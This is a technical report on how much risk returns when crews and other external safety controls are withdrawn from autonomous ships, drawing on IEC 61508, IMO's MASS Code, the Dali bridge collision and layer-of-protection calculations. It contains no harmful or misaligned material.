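# Residual risk when human intervention and other external safety controls are reduced on autonomous ships

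## What external controls and residual risk are

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. Software may steer it, people ashore may run its machinery, and a small crew may stay aboard. Its safety depends partly on its automation and partly on external controls, which are measures outside the automation, such as a watchkeeper on the bridge, an engineer who can repair a pump, a tug, a shore station that monitors traffic, or a speed limit. If an owner withdraws one of these controls or moves it ashore, the risk it was reducing returns unless something else reduces that risk instead.

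The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, did not have to spell this out in its older rules because it assumed that every ship would have at least a minimum crew aboard. The IMO acknowledges this assumption in the preamble to its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a non-mandatory code for ships where it no longer holds.

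Suppose a coastal freighter is crossing a bay at night under an autonomous navigation system. A small fishing boat ahead returns a weak radar echo, which the tracking software discards as sea clutter, so the freighter holds its course. The officer of the watch sees the boat's lights through the window, takes the helm and passes astern of it. The automated function failed and a person outside it prevented a collision, quite possibly without any record of the event. Without an officer on the bridge, a remote operator might spot the lights on a camera feed and act in time, the fisherman might move, or a local speed limit might make the impact survivable. The residual risk is the risk that remains despite these measures.

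Accident statistics count human errors but leave out most of the accidents people prevent. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, makes this point with British road figures. A government minister had promoted self-driving cars on the ground that 85% of road accidents involve human error. Great Britain recorded 1,752 road deaths in the year to June 2019, and Fowler accepts that roughly 1,450 of them involved human error. But removing drivers would not necessarily reduce deaths by that number, because drivers also prevent accidents, and nobody counts those. Fowler has no figure for them either, and writes only of "countless millions" of opportunities for a fatal accident. The argument applies to ships with little change, since casualty reports list the watchkeeper's mistakes but omit nearly all the accidents the watchkeeper prevented.

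### Hazard, risk, mitigation and residual risk

IMO defines hazards as situations that could threaten human life, health, property or the environment. The fishing boat in the dark is one. Risk adds likelihood and severity. IEC (1997), in the draft vocabulary for the first edition of the functional safety standard IEC 61508, defines it as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and how severe that harm is. (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes standards for electrical and electronic equipment.)

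The definition of "harm" has changed in a way that affects crewless ships. In the 1997 text, it meant injury to people, and damage to property or the environment counted only if it led to such injury. The 2010 wording, which Fowler reproduces, counts damage to property and the environment even if nobody is hurt. A crewless ship that grounds on an uninhabited reef and loses its fuel clearly causes harm under the newer definition, though it might have caused almost none under the older one. Removing the crew lowers one part of the risk because fewer people are aboard to be hurt, but an assessor using the newer definition must also consider the risk to property and the environment.

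In the MASS Code, mitigation means a measure that stops an unsafe condition from turning into a loss, so the officer's turn to pass astern is mitigation. Process engineers often use the word more narrowly, for measures that reduce the consequences after the harmful event has begun, such as a fire-extinguishing system. An assessment team with both shipping and functional safety people should agree early on which sense it is using. From here on, this report uses the Code's broader sense.

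IEC defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after protective measures have been taken". IMO defines 44 terms in the Code, including "intolerable risk" but not residual risk. The IEC definition needs tightening for practical work, because assessors can subtract only the measures they chose to credit. In this report, residual risk means the risk that remains after counting all the measures credited in an assessment. The calculated figure is too low if the assessor credits a tug that the port has stopped providing. Leaving out a helpful traffic service makes the figure too high, which does little harm unless someone withdraws the service because they think it contributes nothing.

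Fowler divides residual risk into three parts. The first comes from situations that would defeat the protective measures even if every one of them worked perfectly, so better reliability cannot reduce it. The second comes from measures failing to act. The third comes from measures acting wrongly and creating a new danger, as when a remote operator misreads the camera picture and turns the freighter towards the fishing boat. Fowler criticizes transport safety assessors for concentrating on failures and giving too little attention to whether a measure could have done the job in the first place.

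### How IEC 61508 divides up risk reduction

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that detect a dangerous condition and act on it. It grew out of the process industries and is now a general framework for many other industries. The MASS Code lists it among the methods that a ship's risk assessment may use. Part 5 of the standard, whose draft is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), contains its basic model of risk reduction.

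The picture is a horizontal line on which risk increases to the right. At the right-hand end stands the risk of the "equipment under control" with no designated protection at all. Further left stands the tolerable risk, which IEC defines as the risk that society accepts in a given context. The distance between the two is the *necessary risk reduction*. A longer arrow, the *actual* risk reduction, runs from the same starting point past the tolerable level to the residual risk. Under the arrows IEC divides the reduction among those who supply it, and in 1997 there were three of them:

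- electrical, electronic and programmable electronic safety-related systems;
- safety-related systems that use some other technology, such as a relief valve;
- "external risk reduction facilities", with a drain system, a fire wall and a bund (a wall that contains spills) as the examples.

IEC's second edition (2010) replaced the third name with "other risk reduction measures" and merged the second group into the third, leaving only two groups, the electronic safety systems and everything else. The 2010 edition is still current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of a third edition.

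IEC drew the residual risk to the left of the tolerable risk, but nothing in the diagram guarantees that it ends up there. Sending the tug away, for instance, shortens one of the contributions underneath and moves the residual risk to the right. If it passes the tolerable risk, another measure has to make up the difference.

The IEC standard's way of thinking about risk applies readily to autonomous ships, but the standard has two gaps, both in the measures that matter most when a crew leaves. First, it relies on the other risk reduction measures to reach the tolerable level of risk but sets no requirements for them. Fowler supposes that the committee saw them as non-functional, and argues that they deserve the same rigour as the electronics because road layouts, runway layouts and fixed air routes contribute so much to transport safety. Second, the standard accepts that a person can form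 part of a safety-related system, for example by reading a display and taking a safety action, but does not cover the human factors of design in detail. An owner could therefore follow it for the collision-avoidance electronics and still have no method for estimating how much the watchkeeper had reduced the risk.

The crew's place in the diagram depends on what they are doing. An officer who responds to an alarm can count as part of a safety-related system if the designers have given the officer that role. But an officer who is steering belongs to the control system of the equipment, just as Fowler places the driver of an ordinary car inside the car's control system. IEC's starting point, the risk with no designated protection, already includes that control system and the related human factors. Replacing the officer with software therefore changes the starting risk, and if that risk increases,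 so does the necessary risk reduction. An assessor who only removes the lost protective measures from the crewed ship's diagram will miss this change.

IEC (2010) partly allowed for the difference in Part 5 of the second edition. It labels the original diagram "low demand", for protection that acts only on the rare occasions when it is needed, and has separate diagrams for high-demand and continuous operation. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, concludes that where safety depends on a control function that works continuously in normal operation, that function falls within functional safety. Steering a ship through traffic is such a function.

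Lundteigen also sorts safety measures into technical ones, active or passive, and organisational ones, such as alarm-response procedures, evacuation plans and the assignment of roles. Both groups depend on human and organisational factors. A fire pump is a technical measure, but it still works in its tenth year because somebody has tested and repaired it. Withdrawing the crew therefore removes organisational measures and can also weaken technical measures that remain on the ship and in its drawings.

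### Where the system boundary runs

IEC's old category of "external" facilities consisted mostly of concrete and steel structures. A ship's external controls are a wider group that can include people. A measure is external if it lies outside the system boundary, which the assessor draws around whatever is under assessment. The same person can therefore be part of the system in one assessment and an external control in another.

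| Measure | Boundary around the navigation software | Boundary around the ship | Boundary around the ship and its remote operations centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer on the bridge | outside | inside | inside |
| Remote operator ashore | outside | outside | inside |
| Vessel traffic service | outside | outside | outside |
| Harbour tug | outside | outside | outside |

IMO draws the widest of these three boundaries. The Code applies to the ship and any associated remote operations centre, which is a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. The risk assessment the Code calls for has to cover the relevant functions both aboard and in the centre. Traffic services, ports and pilots are outside the boundary, as "third parties" who engage with the ship without taking part in its operation.

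The assessment therefore covers the remote operator, even though the operator is not on the ship. The operator is still an external control, which here means a measure that is not part of the *automated system*. Separating the question of whether the assessment covers the operator from the question of whether the operator is an external control prevents two mistakes. The assessor may count the operator twice, once in the reliability figure for the remote operations centre and again as an independent safeguard for the ship. Or the ship's designers and the centre's managers may each assume that the other's assessment covers the operator, so that nobody examines whether one person can watch the traffic and the engine alarms at the same time.

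The Code allows an assessment of the whole ship, of individual functions, or of both. Assessing each function separately is easier to do well, but every additional boundary between functions is another place where a control can be overlooked, so the Code asks assessors who take this route to consider the effects on other functions. Those effects can arise entirely ashore. IMO gives the example of a centre approved to control one ship that then takes on a second. The first ship may then get only half of an operator's attention, even though nothing on board has changed.

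### From degrees of autonomy to modes of operation

IMO's first classification of these ships was coarser. It distinguished four degrees of autonomy for a review of IMO's conventions, which was completed in 2021. At degree one, seafarers aboard operate the ship with the help of automated processes and decision support. At degree two, people at another location control the ship, but seafarers are aboard and can take over. At degree three, people control the ship remotely with no seafarers aboard. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes the decisions and determines the actions.

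The degrees were good enough for identifying which conventions presuppose a crew. They are a poor basis for a risk assessment because they describe where people are more than what those people do for safety. Two ships of degree two may each have four people aboard, but if only one ship has an engineer who can restart a failed generator, the ships have different external controls and different residual risks.

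In the Code, IMO uses *modes of operation* instead. A mode is the condition under which a function runs: autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board. The mode may change between phases of a voyage. For example, a ship might leave harbour with its crew steering, cross open water under autonomous navigation with a remote operator supervising, and run its engine room autonomously throughout. For each mode, the owner is to describe which functions are autonomous or remote, which human or software "agent" performs them, who supervises, where those agents are, and which other systems and roles take part. This description provides most of a list of external controls. It also shows when each control is present, since a pilot who boards for the last hour of a 21-hour voyage is not a control during the first 20 hours.

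These descriptions belong in the concept of operations, the document that sets out how the ship will be used, controlled and supervised, including who can intervene aboard and who from shore. The operational envelope states the conditions and limits within which the ship is meant to operate safely: sea area, traffic, weather, quality of the communication link, and the division of tasks between people and systems. Because the envelope depends on this division of tasks, one drawn up for a supervised ship may not hold for an unsupervised ship, even in the same weather.

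The Code also has a narrower term, the operational design domain, for the conditions that a single system can handle. When one system leaves its domain, the ship may still be inside its envelope, in what the Code calls a degraded state. The freighter's tracking software was arguably outside its domain with the fishing boat, but the ship stayed inside its envelope because an officer was looking out of the window. Without the officer, the same lapse could carry the ship out of its envelope, and it should then enter a predefined fallback state.

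### Ships with reduced or no crew in late 2026

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), which announces the Code, describes the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited and reports a growing number of successful trials. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, for entry into force in January 2032. Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, reports in *MASS Momentum* that attention has moved from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported operation, and adds that a higher level of autonomy is not always better.

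The working examples come mostly from survey and surveillance. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026), an executive at the marine data company Ocean Infinity, describes two kinds of operation there. In coastal surveillance in the Middle East, several vessels with nobody aboard work at the same time while operators in an onshore control centre monitor them and intervene when necessary. On the company's large survey ships, a reduced crew stays aboard, and specialists ashore control the survey equipment, watch for marine mammals and check the data. SEA-KIT, which builds uncrewed craft, has built one of its X-class vessels for the survey company Fugro. Small craft like these can fall below 500 gross tonnage, where IMO only invites governments to apply the Code as far as practicable.

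Haagensen writes that control is "redistributed, not removed". That seems a fair description of staffing, but as a claim about safety it would need evidence that the article lacks. The article includes no incident figures and comes from a company that sells the service. Haagensen does acknowledge that systems have to be more resilient because people cannot always reach the equipment immediately, and that engineers have to design fault recovery in advance. Haagensen also says that a small team can oversee several vessels only if the data flow and decision-making process let the team stay aware of them all.

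## Listing the controls that crews and others now supply

An owner who says that a new ship redistributes control needs a list of what people did before. No standard document contains this list. The safe manning document covers crew numbers and qualifications, the safety management system covers procedures, and the drawings cover equipment. The assessor has to compile the list from all three and then ask the crew what they do.

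### Building the inventory

It is better to start from functions than from job titles, because one officer may perform a dozen functions, and a new concept of operations may give some to software and some to shore staff and leave others unassigned. Øie, Norstein and colleagues (2020) offer a usable breakdown by function in *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, the first part of SAFEMASS, a project that the classification society DNV GL carried out for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). They divided each main function into sub-functions by asking how a ship performs it, then checked the result by asking why the ship needs each sub-function. They identified 9 functions for the bridge, 11 for the deck, 8 for control and monitoring and 7 for abnormal situations. They also separated the bridge and deck functions that a ship performs in port from those it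 performs under way.

They then limited their two-day hazard workshop to the functions that automation would affect most, which was reasonable given the time. An inventory of controls should cover the other functions too, because the person who looks after a function can be removed even if nobody plans to automate it.

For each function and voyage phase, the assessor asks what could go wrong, then records who would notice, who would decide, who would act and what outside help they would expect. A few lines for the coastal freighter might look like this:

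| Situation and phase | Who detects it | Who decides | Who acts | Outside help assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small boat ahead, open water at night | Officer of the watch, by eye | Officer of the watch | Same officer, at the helm | The boat moves |
| Blackout, port approach | Engineer on watch, from lights and alarms | Chief engineer | Engineer, closing breakers by hand | A tug, if one is close |
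| Cargo fire, any phase | Detector, or a seafarer who smells smoke | Master | Crew with hoses | Firefighting vessels, advice from shore |
| Flooding, any phase | Bilge alarm, or a seafarer on rounds | Master and chief engineer | Crew, closing valves and rerouting pipes | Salvage tug |
| Drift out of the channel, under pilotage | Pilot and bridge team | Pilot, under the master's supervision | Helmsman | Tugs, traffic service |

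The entry for detection should state how a problem is detected as well as who detects it. *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels* (Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala, 2017) reviews a hundred accidents. In one cargo accident, the crew could take corrective action only because somebody noticed an odour. In some of the flooding cases, the crew found the problem after every sensor had missed it. A designer who reads "crew detects leak" will fit another sensor, which may not replace what the crew did.

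Under "who acts", a single word such as "firefighting" can stand for many tasks. When cargo caught fire aboard the container ship *Charlotte Maersk* in 2010, the crew, support ships and a firefighting aircraft needed at least 24 hours to bring the fire under control. People rigged hoses to places with no direct access and opened containers to put out small fires inside. On a crewless ship, "firefighting" often means a fixed system that floods a space with gas, which does only part of this work.

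The inventory should list each kind of outside help separately, because each depends on somebody else detecting, deciding and acting. A tug can help only if it is nearby and available and the ship is moving slowly enough. A traffic service can warn a ship only if somebody answers the radio. Other ships are also a control, because Rule 17 of the international collision regulations allows a ship with right of way to take avoiding action when the other fails to give way, and eventually requires it. The inventory should also list what the ship supplies to others. After a collision, for example, its crew may have to pick up survivors from the other vessel.

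Procedures and operating limits are harder to fit into the columns. A speed limit, for example, gives everyone else more time to respond, although it detects nothing itself. The assessor should therefore record on every line how much time people would have and how much they would need. It also helps to note the source of each entry, since a control known only from a talk with the bosun (the senior deck hand) is easily left out of the next revision. The finished inventory is used later to rate each function.

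### The *Dali* in Baltimore, March 2024

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* left Baltimore at night with 21 crew members and two pilots aboard, lost electrical power twice and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge collapsed and six road workers died. The details here come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025). The *Dali* was an ordinary crewed ship, and it is a good test case for an inventory of controls because the investigators reconstructed, almost to the second, what each person contributed.

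A loose signal wire in the switchboard caused a breaker to open, which cut the low-voltage supply. The lights, the steering pumps and the main engine's cooling pump stopped, and eight seconds later the engine shut down automatically because cooling water pressure was low. The bow was then about 3,200 feet (975 metres) from the bridge and the ship was making nearly 9 knots. The ship hit the bridge 4 minutes and 9 seconds after the first blackout.

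| Minutes and seconds after the first blackout | Who acted | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:58 | Electrician | Closed two breakers by hand | Low-voltage power and two steering pumps back |
| 0:59 | Senior pilot | Phoned the pilots' dispatcher to get the bridge closed | Started the road closure |
| 1:38 | Senior pilot | Called for tugs | Nearest responding tug was 16 minutes away |
| 2:02 | Senior pilot | Ordered the port anchor dropped | Bosun freed the brake at 3:42, too late |
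| 2:36 | Electrician | Closed the other pair of breakers after a second blackout | Low-voltage power back again |
| 2:56 | Third engineer | Restarted a fuel pump by hand | Fuel pressure back for two generators |
| 3:21 | Police officers | Blocked the road at both ends | No traffic crossing at impact |

**The crew.** In near darkness, with alarms sounding continuously, the engineers worked out that the high-voltage side was still live and only the low-voltage side had failed. The NTSB judged their response timely. The electrician restored power after 58 seconds, but the NTSB found that it would have returned in about 10 if the crew had left the transformer breakers in automatic mode.

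The second blackout had a different cause. For at least seven months the crew had supplied fuel to two of the generators with a flushing pump meant for maintenance. Unlike the proper supply pumps, it could not restart automatically after a power loss, so the generators ran short of fuel and the third engineer had to go two decks down to restart it. An inventory of controls could accurately list "engineer restores fuel supply", but the crew's workaround had created the need for that control.

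Another control was an override button on the navigation bridge, which could cancel the engine shutdown if someone pressed it within six seconds of the shutdown alarm. The NTSB considered it unrealistic to expect this with so many other alarms sounding in the dark, so an assessor who credited the override would have counted a control that gave no protection in practice.

The pilots tried the rudder, the anchor, the bow thruster and the tugs. These gave almost no protection at that place and time, although they would look like four layers of protection on a list. The rudder was less effective without the propeller turning, and the other three needed more time or a slower ship. The thruster had not restarted after the blackout, and in any case had no useful effect above 5 knots. The tugs had been alongside until about 17 minutes before the blackout, when the pilot released them at the usual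 point. The NTSB concluded that the pilots and the crew on the ship's bridge had acted promptly, but that their actions were ineffective because the ship lost propulsion so close to the bridge it was approaching.

The pilots' most useful action was a phone call of about seven seconds, which led police to close the bridge to traffic. Protocol required the dispatcher to call the Coast Guard first, but the dispatcher saw the Maryland Transportation Authority's number on the contact list, fell back on earlier training and called that first. Police officers were already at both ends of the bridge only because a crew was repairing potholes that night. They stopped traffic 48 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that the closure prevented a greater loss of life, but did not estimate how many lives it saved.

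The closure did not help the seven road workers and the inspector already on the bridge. The officers had the inspector's phone number, but they planned to drive out to warn the crew once a colleague relieved them. If the workers had heard the warning when the police did, they would have had 1 minute and 29 seconds before the collapse, which the NTSB thought might have been enough time to reach safety.

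This closure was mitigation in the Code's sense, and it worked. But the Key Bridge had no system for warning motorists, and on a night without roadworks there might have been no police there either, so an assessor could not have counted on those officers for the ship's next departure.

### Controls that nobody wrote down

The *Dali*'s operator, Synergy, required an engineer, an oiler and the chief engineer to be in the engine room in restricted waters, but let the chief engineer decide whether the electrician should be there too. The electrician restored power twice, yet an inventory of controls copied from company policy would have left the electrician out.

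Informal work can also weaken a control, as the use of the flushing pump shows. Synergy's technical staff ashore were in touch with the ship at least daily, had live data from its equipment and carried out inspections lasting a week or more, but they did not know how the crew was using the pump. At least one other ship in the fleet used its pump the same way. An assessor working from drawings would probably not have discovered the practice either.

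Successful recoveries leave even fewer traces. The *Dali* had two blackouts in port on the day before the accident, the second because the same pump failed to restart. The crew restored power and the ship sailed. Even during the accident, the voyage data recorder stopped logging speed, engine and rudder data within seconds of the first blackout, and it never captured the engine room's side of the telephone calls. Investigators filled those gaps because a bridge had collapsed, but few people would do the same for a blackout from which the crew recovered.

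Shipping companies hold some of the missing information because the International Safety Management (ISM) Code makes near-miss reporting mandatory (the shipping magazine Hansa, 2021). However, a near miss is defined as an event that would have caused a loss without a "fortuitous break in the chain of events". An officer who sees a fishing boat and steers around it has not relied on luck, so will probably not file a report.

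The assessor therefore has to look for ordinary work. The assessor can stand a few watches with the crew, ask the engineers what they fixed on the last voyage, and compare the alarm log with the incident file. The comparison is useful because many alarms that cleared without an incident did so because somebody dealt with them.

The ISM Code does not require an operator to list these controls before cutting a crew, or to have a formal process for managing the risks of change. The NTSB noted that aviation safety management includes such a process, and gave staffing levels as an example of a change. IMO began a comprehensive review of the ISM Code in June 2025.

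### Does removing people remove human error?

The best-known argument for crewless ships is that people cause most accidents. De Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda (2021), in *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea*, traced the figures behind this claim. Published estimates of the share of accidents people cause range from about 60% to 90%, but only a few of the sources contain original research, and some citations lead back to studies from the early 1990s. EMSA's overview lists human error as the main contributing cause in 65% of recorded accidents.

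Fowler's objection that such figures leave out the accidents people prevent also applies to the 65%, and de Vos and colleagues add a second one. Usually nobody reports an equipment failure that the crew fixes, but when the crew cannot fix it, the report may cite human error as the cause because somebody responded inadequately.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet has 100 accidents a year, 65 of them due to crew error, and that its crews also stop 1,000 dangerous situations a year from becoming accidents. If automation eliminates all 65 but stops only 93% of the 1,000, the fleet will have the other 35 accidents plus 70 new ones, for a total of 105, slightly more than before. The result depends almost entirely on how many dangerous situations crews stop from becoming accidents, and nobody has that number.

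"Human error" also includes mistakes by people who were never aboard. The *Dali*'s wire came loose because a wrongly placed label band had kept it from going fully into its terminal, a fault the ship would also have had without a crew.

#### Replaying accidents without a crew

Wróbel and colleagues examined 100 investigation reports on accidents between 1999 and 2015, involving 119 vessels. For each accident, they asked whether it would have been more or less likely without a crew, and whether the consequences would have been worse. They left out most accidents in phases such as berthing, where they expected a crew to be aboard anyway.

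For the first question, they sorted the causes into 21 categories and decided in advance how having no crew would affect each one. For the second, they used a checklist, rating the outcome worse if, for example, someone had to enter an enclosed space or reconfigure a system by hand, and better if people aboard had died or got in the way of the response.

The accident became less likely in 47% of cases and more likely in 16%. Nearly all of the gain was in navigation, where 24 of 33 groundings and 16 of 19 collisions became less likely. But of 24 fires and explosions, six became less likely and seven more likely, and 16 would have done more damage. Flooding would have done more damage in six of nine cases.

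These are judgements, and Wróbel and colleagues rated only about 30% of them as having low uncertainty. They assumed that the control system detects unexpected situations in ample time, an assumption that favours the crewless ship and that they called somewhat idealistic. Their checklist tends to count against the crewless ship, because it leads to ratings of "worse" more readily than "better".

The 47% also depends on the mix of accidents. Groundings and collisions made up 52% of the sample but 73% of accidents worldwide, according to figures Wróbel and colleagues cite. Applying their results for each group to the worldwide mix raises the 47% to about 60%. In the database that de Vos and colleagues used, navigation accidents are only 44% of serious accidents, and the same calculation gives about 42%. The contrast between navigation accidents and fires seems more reliable than any single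 total. Wróbel and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not account for the accidents crews had prevented, because there are no public data on them.

#### Counting lives and ships

De Vos and colleagues studied 14,887 serious accidents to cargo, fishing and service ships from 2000 to 2018, in which 3,306 people died and 1,724 ships were lost. They built six scenarios. Three remove the crew without changing the number of accidents, and the other three keep the crew but vary the share of navigation accidents that automation prevents, from none to all.

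| Ships affected | Fewer deaths if the crew leaves and accidents stay the same | Fewer deaths if the crew stays and all navigation accidents stop | Fewer ships lost if all navigation accidents stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ships under 120 m | 47.4% | 12.8% | 14.2% |
| All cargo ships | 69.5% | 15.7% | 20.8% |
| All ships in the study | 100% | 21% | 30% |

Most of the saving in lives comes from having nobody aboard to be killed. The study probably understates this benefit because it leaves out workplace deaths such as falls overboard. But the benefit does not extend to people outside the ship. When the *Dali* hit a road bridge, everyone killed was on the bridge.

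De Vos and colleagues hold fires, machinery failures and foundering constant, on the ground that regulators and the public would not accept ships that were less safe than crewed ones. This assumption is the weak point, because an assessment of residual risk has to establish whether those accidents would increase. They account for about 70% of the ships lost, and they are the ones in which repair, firefighting and damage control matter most. If automation prevented half of the navigation losses but crewless ships suffered 21% more losses of the other kinds, the total number of ships lost would not change.

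Neither team in these early studies had an operating record of large crewless cargo ships to compare with, and Wróbel and colleagues wrote when they expected the first crewless merchant ships to be 10 to 15 years away. Their figures are useful for deciding where to look first, which on this evidence is the engine room and the cargo hold, but not for estimating a ship's risk.

### What a smaller crew can still do

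Many owners will reduce a crew long before they remove it, and Øie and colleagues examined this case. They designed three highly automated ships on paper, with qualified operators aboard, a bridge that is empty part of the time and no control from shore. They held a hazard workshop and built fault trees for collision and for loss of stability, but had too little data to calculate any risk.

The proposed crews are small. A 500-passenger ferry would have a crew of four: one person for bridge and deck, one for the engines, and two able seamen who would also help in an evacuation. A container feeder between Bremerhaven and Kristiansand would have two bridge and deck operators and two engine operators. They would work 12-hour shifts and cook for themselves.

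On such a ship a person still has to step in when the automation reaches its limits, but that person may be away from the bridge. According to Øie and colleagues, the system must detect that it needs help, and the operator must notice a portable alarm, get to the bridge, understand the situation and still have the skill to act. The operator may be inside a tank or in a noisy space, or the device may have run out of battery. The colleague who should provide backup may be asleep or ill. An operator who has seen the system cope many times may also decide not to go. Øie and colleagues recommend, among other measures, alerting the off-duty operator when nobody acknowledges an alarm, and giving earlier warning when the operator is further from the bridge. Whether someone ashore could intervene in time instead needs to be tested separately.

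They also found that a small crew may let minor faults accumulate. More sensors produce more alarms, and a busy operator may acknowledge them one by one without investigating. Their example is a damaged cargo hatch, which seems harmless until poor route planning takes the ship into a storm and waves break over the deck.

An inventory should therefore record how many people a recovery needs at once, as well as which skills. The *Dali* had four engine department crew on duty that night. The third engineer was being sent down to the fuel pump around the time the electrician was closing the second pair of breakers. On the container feeder, with its 12-hour shifts, one engine operator would be on duty to do both jobs.

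## Calculating the risk left when a control is removed

An inventory shows who would notice a problem, decide and act. To work out how much risk returns when one of those people leaves, the assessor also has to estimate how often the ship needs each control and how often the control fails. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the process industries, combines these estimates by multiplication. It follows one accident scenario at a time, from an initiating event through every layer that could still prevent the accident:

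accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × probability that layer 1 fails × probability that layer 2 fails × …

Only the first term is a frequency. HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assigns an annual rate to an error or fault that starts the scenario and a probability to a person or device that is there to stop it. That probability is the layer's *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work when needed. One divided by this probability is the *risk reduction factor*, so a layer that fails one time in 20 makes the accident 20 times rarer.

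### A collision with and without the watch

Suppose twice a year a freighter's automated lookout fails to detect a ship on a collision course. The officer on the bridge fails to catch the error with probability 0.05, and the other ship fails to avoid the freighter with probability 0.1. A remote operator in the officer's place would fail to catch the error with probability 0.2. These figures and all later ones for this freighter are illustrative.

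| Arrangement | Calculation | Collisions per year | Years per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer on watch | 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| No watch | 2 × 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Remote operator instead | 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.04 | 25 |

Removing the watch multiplies the collision frequency by 20, the watch's risk reduction factor. The remote operator's factor is only 5, so replacing the watch with the remote operator makes collisions four times as frequent. An owner can still report an 80% reduction in collisions by comparing the remote operator with no watch at all.

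The Japan Ship Technology Research Association's *Risk analysis procedure for MASS* combines frequency and severity using logarithmic scales. A frequency index of 3 means one event a year in a fleet of 1,000 ships, and each additional point means ten times as many events. The freighter scores 4 with its watch, 5.3 without it and 4.6 with the remote operator. The risk index is the sum of the frequency index and a severity index, so if collisions stay equally severe, removing the watch raises the risk index by 1.3, or by 0.6 with the remote operator.

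The officer also helps to prevent groundings and fires, and each needs its own calculation. The total added risk from removing one person is the sum of the added risks for every line of the inventory that lists that person.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) according to how rarely they fail dangerously. It has one scale for low-demand functions, which a plant or ship needs at most once a year, and another for high-demand and continuous ones. A guide from the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs lists the bands for each level.

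| Level | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

By number alone, the freighter's watch falls in the SIL 1 band and the remote operator falls below it. But the low-demand scale does not strictly apply, because two misses a year exceed its limit of one demand a year. An equipment example shows why the limit exists. If a backup sensor fails unnoticed once in ten years on average and a technician tests it every year, a failed sensor will have been out of action for an average of half a year when the technician finds it. Its probability of failure on demand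 is therefore about 0.05. With ten demands a year, the LOPA formula would predict an accident every two years, although the sensor breaks only once in ten years and the first accident would reveal the fault. At that demand rate, failures per hour are the better measure. A probability per demand still makes sense for the watch, because a person's lapse does not last until the next test.

The automated lookout works continuously, so its failures should be measured per hour. For a control system not designed as a safety system, HSE accepts no claim of a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year. The freighter's lookout has two misses a year, about 23 times that rate. If the risk were tolerable only with fewer than 0.09 misses a year, the supplier would have to develop the lookout as a safety-related system.

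### Which controls count as layers

After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in December 2005, British regulators asked similar sites for LOPA studies of tank overfilling. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes what reviewers of those studies found and cites four tests from the process industry standard IEC 61511. A valid protection layer addresses the specific hazardous event, is independent of the other layers, is dependable, and allows regular checks of its performance.

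The other ship in the freighter example arguably fails the last test, because an owner can't check the watchkeeping on someone else's ship. If the assessor leaves the other ship out of the calculation, every collision frequency in the example is ten times higher.

Many of the fuel depot studies credited an "independent alarm" but described only the sensor and the alarm, leaving out the operator's response and the valve or pump that would stop the fuel. The equivalent layer on the freighter includes the camera, data link, display, operator and rudder. If the remote operator's failure probability of 0.2 covers only the human part and the link is down 3% of the time, the whole layer fails with probability 0.224.

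Some studies also took credit for an alarm from the tank gauge in scenarios that began with that gauge failing. The same mistake is easy to make when assessing an autonomous ship. In *passive supervision*, a person is available and steps in when the system raises an alert. But a lookout system that has not detected a ship will not raise an alert about it. Unless a separate device does, the passive supervisor's failure probability in this scenario is close to 1, and the collision frequency returns to about 0.2 a year. A failure probability of 0.2 for the example's remote operator is therefore justified only under *active supervision*, in which the operator watches the function continuously and can step in at any time.

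### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. In a *common cause failure*, one cause disables two or more measures that the assessor counted as separate.

Suppose the remote operator relies on the same cameras and radar as the automated lookout, and a sensor problem blinds both in 5% of the lookout's misses. That leaves 0.1 misses a year that the operator cannot catch. The other ship fails to avoid a collision in one in ten of these, so they cause 0.01 collisions a year even if the operator makes no mistakes. This equals the ship's total collision rate with an officer on the bridge, who could look out of the window.

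An operator who also fails in 20% of the remaining 1.9 misses adds 1.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.038, for a total of 0.048. If *m* is the number of misses a year, *c* the share that blinds the operator too, *p* the operator's failure probability in the rest and *q* that of the other ship, then:

collisions per year = *m* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*] × *q*

Engineers use a similar split for duplicated equipment. IEC (2010) gives a method in Part 6 of IEC 61508 for hardware failures with a shared cause. Its key number is the beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures that also takes out its twin. The 61508 Association (2024) reproduces the formula for two devices of which either one is enough. Leaving out repair times and faults that the devices detect themselves, it reduces to:

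probability that both have failed ≈ [(1 − β)λ*T*]² / 3 + βλ*T* / 2

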